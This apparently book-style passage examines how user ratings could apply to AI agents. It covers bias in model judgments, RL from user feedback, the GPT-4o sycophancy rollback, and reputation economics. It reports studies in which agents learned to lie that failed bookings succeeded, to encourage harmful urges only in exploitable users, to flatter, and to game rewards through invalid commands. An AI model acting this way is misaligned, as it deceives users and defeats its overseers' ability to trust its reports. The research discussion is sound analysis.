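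How people treat an AI agent can depend on the gender or race it is given. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Participants tended to exploit partners labelled as female and to distrust those labelled as male, whether the label called the partner a person or an AI. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. In *I'm Only Human?* (Davis and colleagues, 2023), people who bargained with a sales chatbot judged it more competent with a Black avatar than with a white or Asian one, contrary to common stereotypes about people.

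Suppose two AI agents named Emma and James run on the same model with the same instructions, but users rate Emma 4.6 and James 4.7. The difference doesn't reduce anyone's pay, but it misleads users, who might choose James for a tax question. It also gives operators an incentive to follow stereotypes. An operator whose revenue depends on ratings could try twenty names and voices and keep whichever scored best for each kind of work. Users would then meet male accountants and female carers because earlier users had preferred them.

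Rating bias based on an agent's name is unusually easy to measure, because an operator can run the same agent under two names, assign users to them at random and compare the ratings. With human workers, it is hard to say how much of a rating gap is prejudice, because no two workers are identical. If the gap between an agent's two names is stable, whoever publishes the scores could subtract it, or could require agents to do their rated work under a neutral label.

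### How language models judge people

When an agent rates its user, its own bias can affect the rating. It usually can't see the user, but it reads everything he writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. When asked openly about Black people, the same models gave fairly positive answers. Training with human feedback had improved what the models said about race more than how they reacted to dialect.

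The effect also appears in German. Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that models attached more negative adjectives to dialect speakers and disadvantaged them in decisions. Telling the model explicitly that the writer spoke a dialect made the bias stronger, so an operator that noted a user's dialect in their profile, perhaps to encourage patience, could harm the user.

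Names have less consistent effects. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower. Near a hiring threshold, these differences changed a candidate's chances of being hired by one to three percentage points. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as the company's name and a demand for only the top tenth of applicants, led models to favour Black and female candidates, by up to 12% in interview rates. Instructions to avoid bias, which had seemed to work in simpler tests, did not remove this bias.

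Agents' ratings could also be biased against people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven AI-text detectors. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of essays written by people taking an English-language exam, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners tend to use common words. The detectors weren't rating conduct, but an agent deciding whether a user was a spammer or a bot might rely on the same cue and give an honest user a lower rating for plain, repetitive English.

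None of these experiments had a model score a customer it had worked for, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The results conflict even on which group benefits, so an operator can't assume its own model shares the bias, or lack of bias, measured in another. The operator would have to test its model with edited transcripts, as it would for retaliation, but changing only the user's dialect or name.

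### One model's bias and many drivers' biases

It matters whether a passenger's score comes from 100 prejudiced drivers or one prejudiced model, because drivers disagree with one another. Suppose that drivers take an average of 0.05 stars off passengers with a certain accent, but that individual drivers vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some take off half a star and others add a little. Over 100 trips with different drivers, most of that variation cancels out, and the passenger's average ends up about 0.05 too low, give or take 0.03. The prejudice that drivers share remains, as it did on the home-services platform.

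When a single model gives all the ratings, other raters' biases can't cancel out its own. If its bias is as variable as one driver's, it might well take 0.35 stars off a user's rating, or add 0.25, and it will do the same in the hundredth conversation as in the first. More ratings make the score more stable but no fairer. The user can't wait for a more sympathetic rater, and switching operators may not help, because many operators build on the products of a few developers and the new one may use the same model.

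A biased model can also affect more people than any driver could. If an operator has ten million users, 5% of whom write in a dialect that its model scores 0.07 stars too low, and it closes accounts below a cut-off set as in the driver example, it would close about 26,000 of these users' 500,000 accounts, compared with about 3,100 without the bias.

However, a single bias is easier to find and remove than a million separate ones. An operator can find the gap with edited transcripts, whereas Uber can't replay a trip with a different passenger. Once the operator fixes the model, the gap closes for every user at once. Correcting the scores afterwards is less attractive, because the operator would need to know each user's dialect, or guess their ethnicity, to decide how much to add back.

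Restricting agents to reports of specific misconduct would also help reduce discrimination, because a user's grammar is less likely to influence a model when it reports whether he threatened anyone than when it rates him from one to five stars. The model might still mistake an ordinary phrase in the user's dialect for a threat, so someone who knows the dialect should check a sample of the reports.

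## How a rating changes the party rated

The fourth premise is that the rated party responds to its score by behaving better. Without that response, even an accurate and unbiased score does not improve conduct. A human driver who cleans his car and keeps to the speed limit gives up some time and money today, but he recovers them because a good score lets him keep working next month. The prospect of a rating can therefore improve a ride before anyone has rated it.

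### Employers with invented reputations

In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2018), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov measured what a good reputation is worth to an employer on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Employers there can cheat more easily than workers can, because they may reject finished work for any reason and keep it without paying, and the worker cannot appeal. Many workers therefore used Turkopticon, an independent browser add-on that showed how other workers had rated an employer's generosity, fairness, promptness and communication.

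The researchers created 36 employer accounts with ordinary names such as Mark Kelly. They gave 12 accounts eight to twelve good reviews each, gave another 12 as many bad reviews, and left the rest unrated. Over three days the accounts took hour-long turns offering the same job, which paid 20 cents for listing the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Well-rated employers received about twice as many completed jobs per hour as badly rated ones, and unrated employers about one and a half times as many. The work was about equally accurate for all three groups. On the last afternoon a worker noticed how similar the accounts were and warned others on Reddit that the reviews looked fake. Excluding the last 12 hours and adjusting for the day and hour, well-rated employers had an 84% advantage over badly rated ones, and unrated employers had a 36% advantage.

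Benson and colleagues calculated that an unrated employer would have had to offer 37 cents, and a badly rated one 59 cents, to attract workers as quickly as a well-rated employer offering 20 cents. They based this on other researchers' estimates of how workers respond to pay.

Workers had good reason to check employers' ratings. In a second study, one research assistant picked jobs from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the jobs without knowing the employers' ratings. Well-rated employers rejected about 1% of the work and badly rated ones about 7%. A worker who took jobs only from well-rated employers would have earned $2.83 an hour, compared with just under $2 from either badly rated or unrated ones, mostly because the well-rated employers' jobs took less time for the same pay.

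Benson and colleagues describe a good reputation as collateral, which an employer loses if he cheats. In their model, he goes on paying as long as

(*p* + *v* − *pv*)(*y* − *w*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *y*.

Here *y* is what a finished job is worth to the employer and *w* is the pay he promised, so he keeps *y* − *w* if he pays and *y* if he doesn't. *p* is the share of workers who check ratings, *v* is the chance that a worker who doesn't check them already knows how he pays, and *δ* is the weight he puts on the next job relative to this one. Suppose a job is worth $1 to him, he promised 80 cents, and *δ* is 0.9. If 55% of workers check ratings, roughly the share in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, and 20% of the others already know how he pays, dealing honestly is worth $1.28 to him and cheating is worth $1. Without the ratings, dealing honestly would be worth 40 cents, so he would do better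 to cheat.

The experiment shows that workers reward a good reputation, but not that the reward makes an employer behave better, because the researchers invented the reputations and ran every account the same way. Better evidence of such an effect comes from the Uber drivers who drove more steadily after a warning and the eBay sellers who improved once buyers could criticise them safely.

### Three routes to an AI agent

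An AI agent has no income to protect, so it has nothing to put on the left side of the inequality. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a one-star rating stored in the operator's database does not change the agent by itself. The rating has an effect only if it reaches the agent as information, leads the operator to change the product, or becomes part of the developer's training data.

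Telling the agent its score is the easiest of these. The operator could add a line to its instructions, such as "Your average is 4.2, and users find your answers too long." A capable model would probably then write shorter answers. The complaint is the useful part of that line, because the number alone gives the agent nothing to correct and might only make it more eager to please. The effect also ends when the operator deletes the line. An agent that keeps notes on a user may learn what the user likes without any score.

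The operator can do more, from repairing a faulty tool to withdrawing the agent. Its situation is the closest to the driver's, because an operator with poor ratings loses customers. It therefore has the strongest reason to fix whatever customers notice.

Training goes deepest, because it changes the model itself and lasts until the developer trains it again.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Developers use ratings through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with one or more reward signals, and training adjusts the model to make responses like those that scored well more likely. No user has rated these new responses, so the developer can first train a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how users would rate them.

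Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta built such a reward model from the hearts that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a response (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained the reward model to predict whether a response would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

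In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the middle weight on hearts than to the one trained without them, and 28% more to the version with the highest weight. Both versions had become more positive and bubbly in tone. The paper's results show that helpfulness and safety declined, although its introduction says they were maintained alongside the 28% gain. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so a reward based on hearts discourages refusing.

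More concrete signals can work better. Cursor, the company behind the code editor in METR's first trial, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest. Still, a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found a use for it, whereas a user who gives a heart may only have enjoyed the conversation. The fourth premise can therefore hold for an agent if the developer chooses a signal close to the quality it wants.

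### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to be God, the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

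OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

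An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.75, while predicted thumbs ratings give them 0.60 and 0.75. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.75. If they make up three tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.74, even though neither signal has changed.

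OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. It also said that the chatbot's memory of a user had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The incident is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

Users' opinions also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that a version known internally as HH stood out among several candidates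 because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

User feedback had been part of the problem with the update. After the release, feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days and was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

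### Models trained on simulated users

Flattery is a fairly mild way to earn a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse ones. They had language models play users who gave a thumbs up or down to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. After each round, they trained the model on the ratings and then ran another round.

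In one setting, the model was an agent making bookings, such as flights, and its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the agent learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them, and even to advise them on how to act on the urges.

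Most people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with users, only 2% of whom rewarded it. The others preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave the rest appropriate answers. An average rating would have hidden this, because nearly everyone received good service and the people the model harmed were satisfied too.

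The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking agent from lying, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the trained models.

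These results show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it does so in practice. The researchers designed the users to be exploitable and chose situations in which honesty earned a worse rating. The models were small and are now old, although a larger, 27-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The booking case is the most realistic because it requires only that users can't see what the agent did, which is usually true, and not that they are gullible.

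### What real users reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how sycophantic models are and whether people like it. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and compared the answers with human ones. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of an online forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, but the models took that person's side in 51% of these cases. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures may not describe current ones.

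The study found that people themselves prefer chatbots that take their side, and this preference is likely to last longer. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Two further experiments with imagined conflicts had similar results. In every experiment the other chatbot disapproved, so people may partly have preferred kindness to criticism. A candid but tactful chatbot might have done better.

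Ratings from ordinary use show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs up or down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the AI would distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead him to act in ways that were not his own. For example, the AI might agree that a user's relatives were spying on him, or write the messages that ended his relationship. Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average.

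Approval was well below average when users had sent a message the AI wrote and then said in the same conversation that they regretted it. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

A developer can weaken the effect by rewarding other qualities as well. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful answer, had Claude produce up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The result is better than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but selecting answers with the reward model didn't protect users either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was somewhat inconsistent.

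### Water and small talk

Some drivers offer bottled water, a phone charger and small talk to get five stars. Like AI agents trained on ratings, they learn what customers reward, improving what the rater notices and neglecting the rest. The result may still be harmless or pleasant. An agent that becomes friendlier and explains itself more clearly has improved, even if the aim was a higher score.

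But offering a passenger a bottle of water doesn't make the driving worse, and the passenger can tell the two apart. When an AI advises someone, the flattery is often part of the advice. A user who asks whether to leave his job can't just ignore the agreeable tone, because it has changed the judgement he receives.

Drivers also respond to ratings separately. One may offer water, another may prefer silence, and a third may refuse to speed whatever his passengers want. A passenger who dislikes one driver's manner will probably have a different driver next time. Training, by contrast, changes every copy of the model that the operator runs, so a bad change spreads as fast as a good one, as happened with GPT-4o.

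Training can also act on preferences too slight for a person to notice. If 70% of users approve of candid answers and 73% approve of flattering ones, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,500 ratings of each kind of answer. A driver comparing two ways of talking to passengers would need more than 23,000 trips to collect that many ratings of each, if passengers rated as rarely as they did in Chicago. A popular chatbot could collect enough in an hour, and its training could then favour flattery because of a preference that hardly any individual user would admit to.

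Finally, a driver has to think of a trick for earning stars before he can use it, and he may be ashamed of it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that nobody thought of. When training pushed too hard for heart reactions, Meta's chatbot began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they say goodbye.

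Cursor's agent found less obvious ways to avoid a bad score. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to escape the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor couldn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Users might have seen this as commendable caution. Jackson and colleagues noticed it only because they were also tracking how often the agent made edits, and saw the rate falling. They then changed the reward. They regard each such trick as a kind of bug report, which is reasonable as long as somebody is tracking a measure that reveals the trick.

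### Ratings for monitoring only

A natural reply is that developers should use ratings only for monitoring, not for training. A model that never trains on a rating can't learn to manipulate the person who gives it. The operator could still use ratings to spot a bad update, compare how an agent does at different tasks, and decide which conversations to examine.

This would remove much of the danger. Composer probably would not have learned to issue invalid commands if Cursor had only watched its scores. However, developers also choose among versions of a model, and ratings can influence that choice. Han and colleagues tested their reward model on ten versions that nobody had trained for hearts, and its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts that version got from real users. They recommend using the score, together with other checks, to block the release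 of versions that users would like less. OpenAI seems to have chosen HH in much the same way, using users' approval to decide among finished candidates.

Selecting models by user ratings is a slow form of training. Suppose a developer makes five candidates and releases the one that users rate highest. On average, the winner's approval will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between approval and sycophancy across candidates is 0.5, the winner will also be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than the average candidate. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If a developer repeated this selection five times, starting each time from the last winner, sycophancy would rise by nearly three standard deviations in total, even though the developer never trained on the ratings.

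Selection is still safer than training directly on ratings. Selection is limited to the handful of versions the developer has made, so an elaborate trick would have to appear in one of them for some other reason. Reinforcement learning tries millions of responses and can build a trick step by step. Keeping ratings out of training should therefore do a lot to prevent hidden evasions, but much less to prevent a gradual drift towards pleasing the user.

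Commercial pressure creates the same incentive even if nobody looks at the ratings. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side. An operator that watches only its revenue will thus learn roughly what it would have learned from the ratings. After the withdrawal, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a more objective tone, and many users found the changes that came with GPT-5 in August 2025 jarring, according to VentureBeat. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a chattier manner, which a reviewer at VICE initially found more casual but not sycophantic. The sequence doesn't prove that complaints caused the change. If they did, customers influenced the company in the way they are supposed to, and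 it may have given them a warmer tone without the flattery.

Ratings therefore affect income for AI agents as they do for drivers, but the income goes to the operator. This gives the operator a reason to fix what users dislike and keep what they like, whether or not it is good for them. An operator that promises to use ratings only for monitoring also needs a rule that high ratings can't get a version released if it fails an independent test. OpenAI adopted something close to this after April 2025. It committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

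Someone must still correct the faults that monitoring reveals, possibly with more training. In that case, a trained reviewer could read the conversation and the record of the agent's actions, and the developer could train the model on the reviewer's verdict instead of the user's rating. Reviewers can be fooled too, as Williams and colleagues point out, but the model usually has no information about the person who will review its work, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. A reviewer who sees the failed booking also has no reason to reward the agent for hiding it.

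Reviewers would need to read conversations with high ratings as well as low ones, because Sharma and colleagues found many of the worrying ones among those with a thumbs up. An operator that investigates only complaints would have missed the booking agent's lies until its customers reached the airport, so it should also have someone read a random sample of the conversations that users liked.

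## What the rating is attached to

The fifth premise is that the score stays attached to whoever is responsible for the conduct. This is simple with a human driver, who has the same body, driving licence and Uber account from one day to the next. An AI agent can get a new model overnight under the same name, so its score may describe a model that no longer does the work. Its owner can also keep the model and change the agent's name, which may leave a bad score behind.

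### What an agent's score describes

Suppose the travel company's agent has an average rating of 4.8. That rating could apply to the underlying model, which other companies may use too, or only to the version now running. It could also apply to the operator's instructions and booking tools, or to the travel company as a business, including how readily it refunds a mistake. Users experience all of these together and give a single rating.

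In the spring of 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model had not changed, and the cause was three changes to the product around it. For example, on 16 April Anthropic instructed the agent to be less verbose. Combined with other changes to its instructions, this made its code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. Because the changes reached users at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. If users had rated the model, their low ratings would also have counted against other companies' products that used the same model and worked as well as before.

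*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI, which is roughly one chat session. The identifier could link to incidents involving that session, that user, one dated version of the model or all its versions. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the incident and maintenance history of that particular aircraft. A single instance can go wrong while the others work properly, for example because an attacker has hijacked it, but if the fault is in the model, closing that one session doesn't fix it.

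It is hard to say what counts as one AI. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates: the model's weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and the whole system of model and tools. A rating system can work without an answer, because what matters mainly is who could have prevented the fault. The operator can log each complaint against the instance and then look for the cause. A faulty booking tool should count against the operator, and a model that misreads dates in every product should count against the developer.

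### Ten thousand ratings and a new model

Suppose the agent has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.8 when the operator switches it to a newer model. The new model makes more mistakes, and users would rate it 4.5 on average, but nobody knows this yet.

Newer models are often worse at something. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open models on truthfulness, social bias and safety in *The Moving Target*. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 in a simulation with no real change. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse. One family, Qwen, fell from 51% to 25% on a test of truthfulness. Larger models' scores may change less, and benchmark scores are not user ratings, but the operator can't assume that a model's good record will hold for its successor.

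When the model behind an agent changes, whoever publishes the agent's score could keep the old ratings, discard them or discount them. Discounting makes sense because the instructions, the tools and the company are still the same, and successive models usually have much in common. The right discount depends on how much quality usually changes between models. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the average typically shifts between models by a standard deviation of *τ*, a long record of the old model counts as about *σ*²/*τ*² ratings of the new one. With *σ* at 0.8 and *τ* at 0.2, all 10,000 old ratings count as about 16 new ones.

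If the new ratings do average 4.5, the three methods give these scores:

| New ratings | Keep | Reset | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | none | 4.80 |
| 20 | 4.80 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| 100 | 4.80 | 4.50 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.77 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Keeping the old model's ratings hides the decline almost completely. An average of the last 500 ratings, like Uber's, would at least exclude them after 500 new ones.

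Resetting looks best in the table only because the new ratings average exactly 4.5. With 20 real ratings, the score could easily be 0.2 too high or too low. Resetting also penalizes operators for every update, even one that fixes a security hole, and rewards them for releasing a trivial update to get rid of a bad score. Apple lets App Store developers reset an app's rating when they release a new version, although its *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends doing so sparingly. The app's page then shows customers that the rating was reset, and the developer can't restore the old rating, according to Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*. These rules discourage abuse, but a developer with two stars will still be more eager to reset than one with 4.8.

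Discounting removes most of that temptation, because an agent that had 3.0 before a trivial update still has 3.0 after it. The published score should also show how little evidence now supports it. Otherwise a user who checks it soon after an update will assume that the 4.80 comes from 10,000 customers who used the version he is about to hire.

Unlike Uber, an operator can also give the new model a sample of old tasks before the switch and compare the results. Someone has to judge those results, and the operator can't exactly repeat a booking that depended on that day's prices. Still, a few hundred tasks might reveal the decline before it harms any customers.

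Discounting works only if the publisher of the score knows that the model has changed. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) would have any version change behind an unchanged listing cancel the earlier evidence and require new checks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that records an agent's model, version and configuration. A regulator that had approved version 2.1 could then notice that an agent was secretly running version 3.0-beta. The fingerprint would need a more reliable source than the operator's word. Claude Code's problems in the spring suggest that it should also cover the instructions as well as the model.

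### A thousand copies and a thousand drivers

A rating of one copy of an agent is evidence about all its other copies, whereas a rating of one driver is almost no evidence about other drivers. But the copies also share their faults, so shutting down one bad copy doesn't fix the problem the way removing a bad driver from Uber does.

Shared faults also tend to appear together. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a bad day once in 100 days, independently. About ten of them will have one on any given day, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent all fail whenever a certain condition arises, which happens one day in 100. The average is still ten failures a day, but on most days no copies fail, and on the rest all 1,000 do. The condition might be a redesigned airline website or the date 29 February, and the agent can have a perfect record until it arises.

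A user who hires several copies to check one another therefore gets less protection than he might expect. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model bet on the answers to questions. If the errors of *N* copies have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2.

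Using models from several companies may help even less than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more of the same errors. Both studies concern forecasts or test questions, and agents' mistakes in booking or coding may overlap less. A directory of agents should still show which model each one uses, because five agents rated 4.8 look like five independent choices even if they all run on the same model.

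### Cheap pseudonyms

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a woman who joined an online support group for eating disorders with an invented story. After the group found her out, she moved on to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. At last report, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

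They model the problem as a repeated game. In each round, players pair up at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, they each get 1, and if both cheat, they get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, a share *α* of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrive.

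With permanent names, players can cooperate with everybody except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost all cheating stops. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and come back in the next round as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, which would deter cheating in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental mistake would then end cooperation for everybody.

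A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they expect good treatment later. With *α* at 0.1 and a large population, established players have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to make a new name unattractive. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The average payoff per round can't be much higher than

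1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

which is 0.95 when *α* is 0.1 and 0.89 when it is 0.2. With permanent names it would be close to 1.

Honest newcomers are treated with suspicion because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names. On eBay, some sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before they shipped. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send his cards first. An unknown AI agent might have to charge less, take only small jobs or have a person check everything it does. A large, trusted company could avoid most of these disadvantages, so they would fall mainly on small developers.

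Requiring newcomers to earn trust does more harm when they make up a larger share of participants. Because software changes quickly, a platform that reset every agent's score whenever its model changed might force honest operators to rebuild their reputations several times a year.

An owner can also sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a less reliable sign of skill. Tadelis also found an advantage, since an owner who can sell his name when he leaves has a reason to behave well until then. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire 10,000 good ratings without earning any of them. A platform should therefore discount a score after a change of owner, as it would after a change of model.

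### What a good reputation lets its owner take

A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also persuades people to entrust the agent with more money, some of which it can steal. Gatta and colleagues weigh these two effects in a model where *v*, the volume of business entrusted to an agent, rises with either the level or the maturity (depth) of its reputation. A higher *v* increases both the agent's future income from honesty and the amount it can take in a single act of misconduct.

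They first compare what honesty and cheating pay in a single period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume. It may also have to deposit a stake, money that it forfeits if it cheats. The stake is a fraction *κS* of the volume, and *a* is the cost of locking up each unit of it, such as the interest the money could have earned. An agent that cheats takes a fraction *θ* of the volume, loses its stake, and pays a fixed cost *κR* to get back into trade. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, which only makes honesty dearer, cheating pays more in that period if

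[*θ* − *f* − *κS*(1 − *a*)]*v* − *κR* > 0.

The stake is multiplied by 1 − *a* because an agent that stays honest keeps its stake but bears the cost of locking it up. In the model the agent decides whether to stay honest, but in practice the person or company that controls the agent would usually decide.

This example uses *θ* = 0.4, *f* = 0.05, *a* = 0.02, *v* = 1 and *κR* = 0.1, with one unit equal to $100,000 of travel bookings a month. Without a stake, the operator could take $40,000 of its customers' money. It would give up $5,000 in fees and spend $10,000 on starting again, leaving a gain of $25,000, or 0.25 units. A stake of 0.25/0.98, about 26% of the volume, would remove that gain and cost an honest operator about $500 a month, a tenth of its fees.

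The same operator would have had no reason to cheat when it was new. With a volume of $20,000, it could have taken $8,000, but would have lost $1,000 in fees and spent $10,000 on starting again. In this example, cheating becomes profitable above a volume of about $28,600. An operator could reach that volume with easy work, because an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. They would replace the single score with separate credentials for particular kinds of work.

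The one-period condition ignores future income, which the full model includes. Let *β* be the present value of a dollar due next period. If the volume stays the same, an honest operator's fees are worth *fv*/(1 − *β*). With *β* at 0.95, that is $100,000, compared with the $30,000 the operator would have after cheating and paying to start again, assuming the new identity earned almost nothing. With *β* at 0.8, the fees are worth only $25,000, so the operator would make more by cheating.

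Gatta and colleagues also work out when a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If reputations change slowly and there is no stake, this happens when *θ*(1 − *β*) > *f*. In the example, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if *β* is below 0.875 and less tempting if it is above. They expect *β* to be higher for agents whose customers arrive more often, so a busy agent has more reason to protect its reputation. An operator that plans to close next month or expects a reset at the next update has little reason to do so.

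In the full model, an agent that cheats may keep its name and get a bad rating, or it may have to start again with almost no record. Starting again is usually the harsher punishment for an agent with a long record, because one bad rating changes that record very little. In the model's numerical calculations, a forced restart generally left fewer situations in which an agent gained by cheating than a bad rating did. A platform that catches an agent stealing should therefore cancel its whole record, not just add a one-star rating to its other 10,000 ratings.

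Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real agent markets. The model also assumes that a cheat always forfeits the stake. If only half of all cheats were caught, the stake in the example would have to rise to about 52% of volume, which is more than the agent could steal.

### Identifiers, and what they reveal

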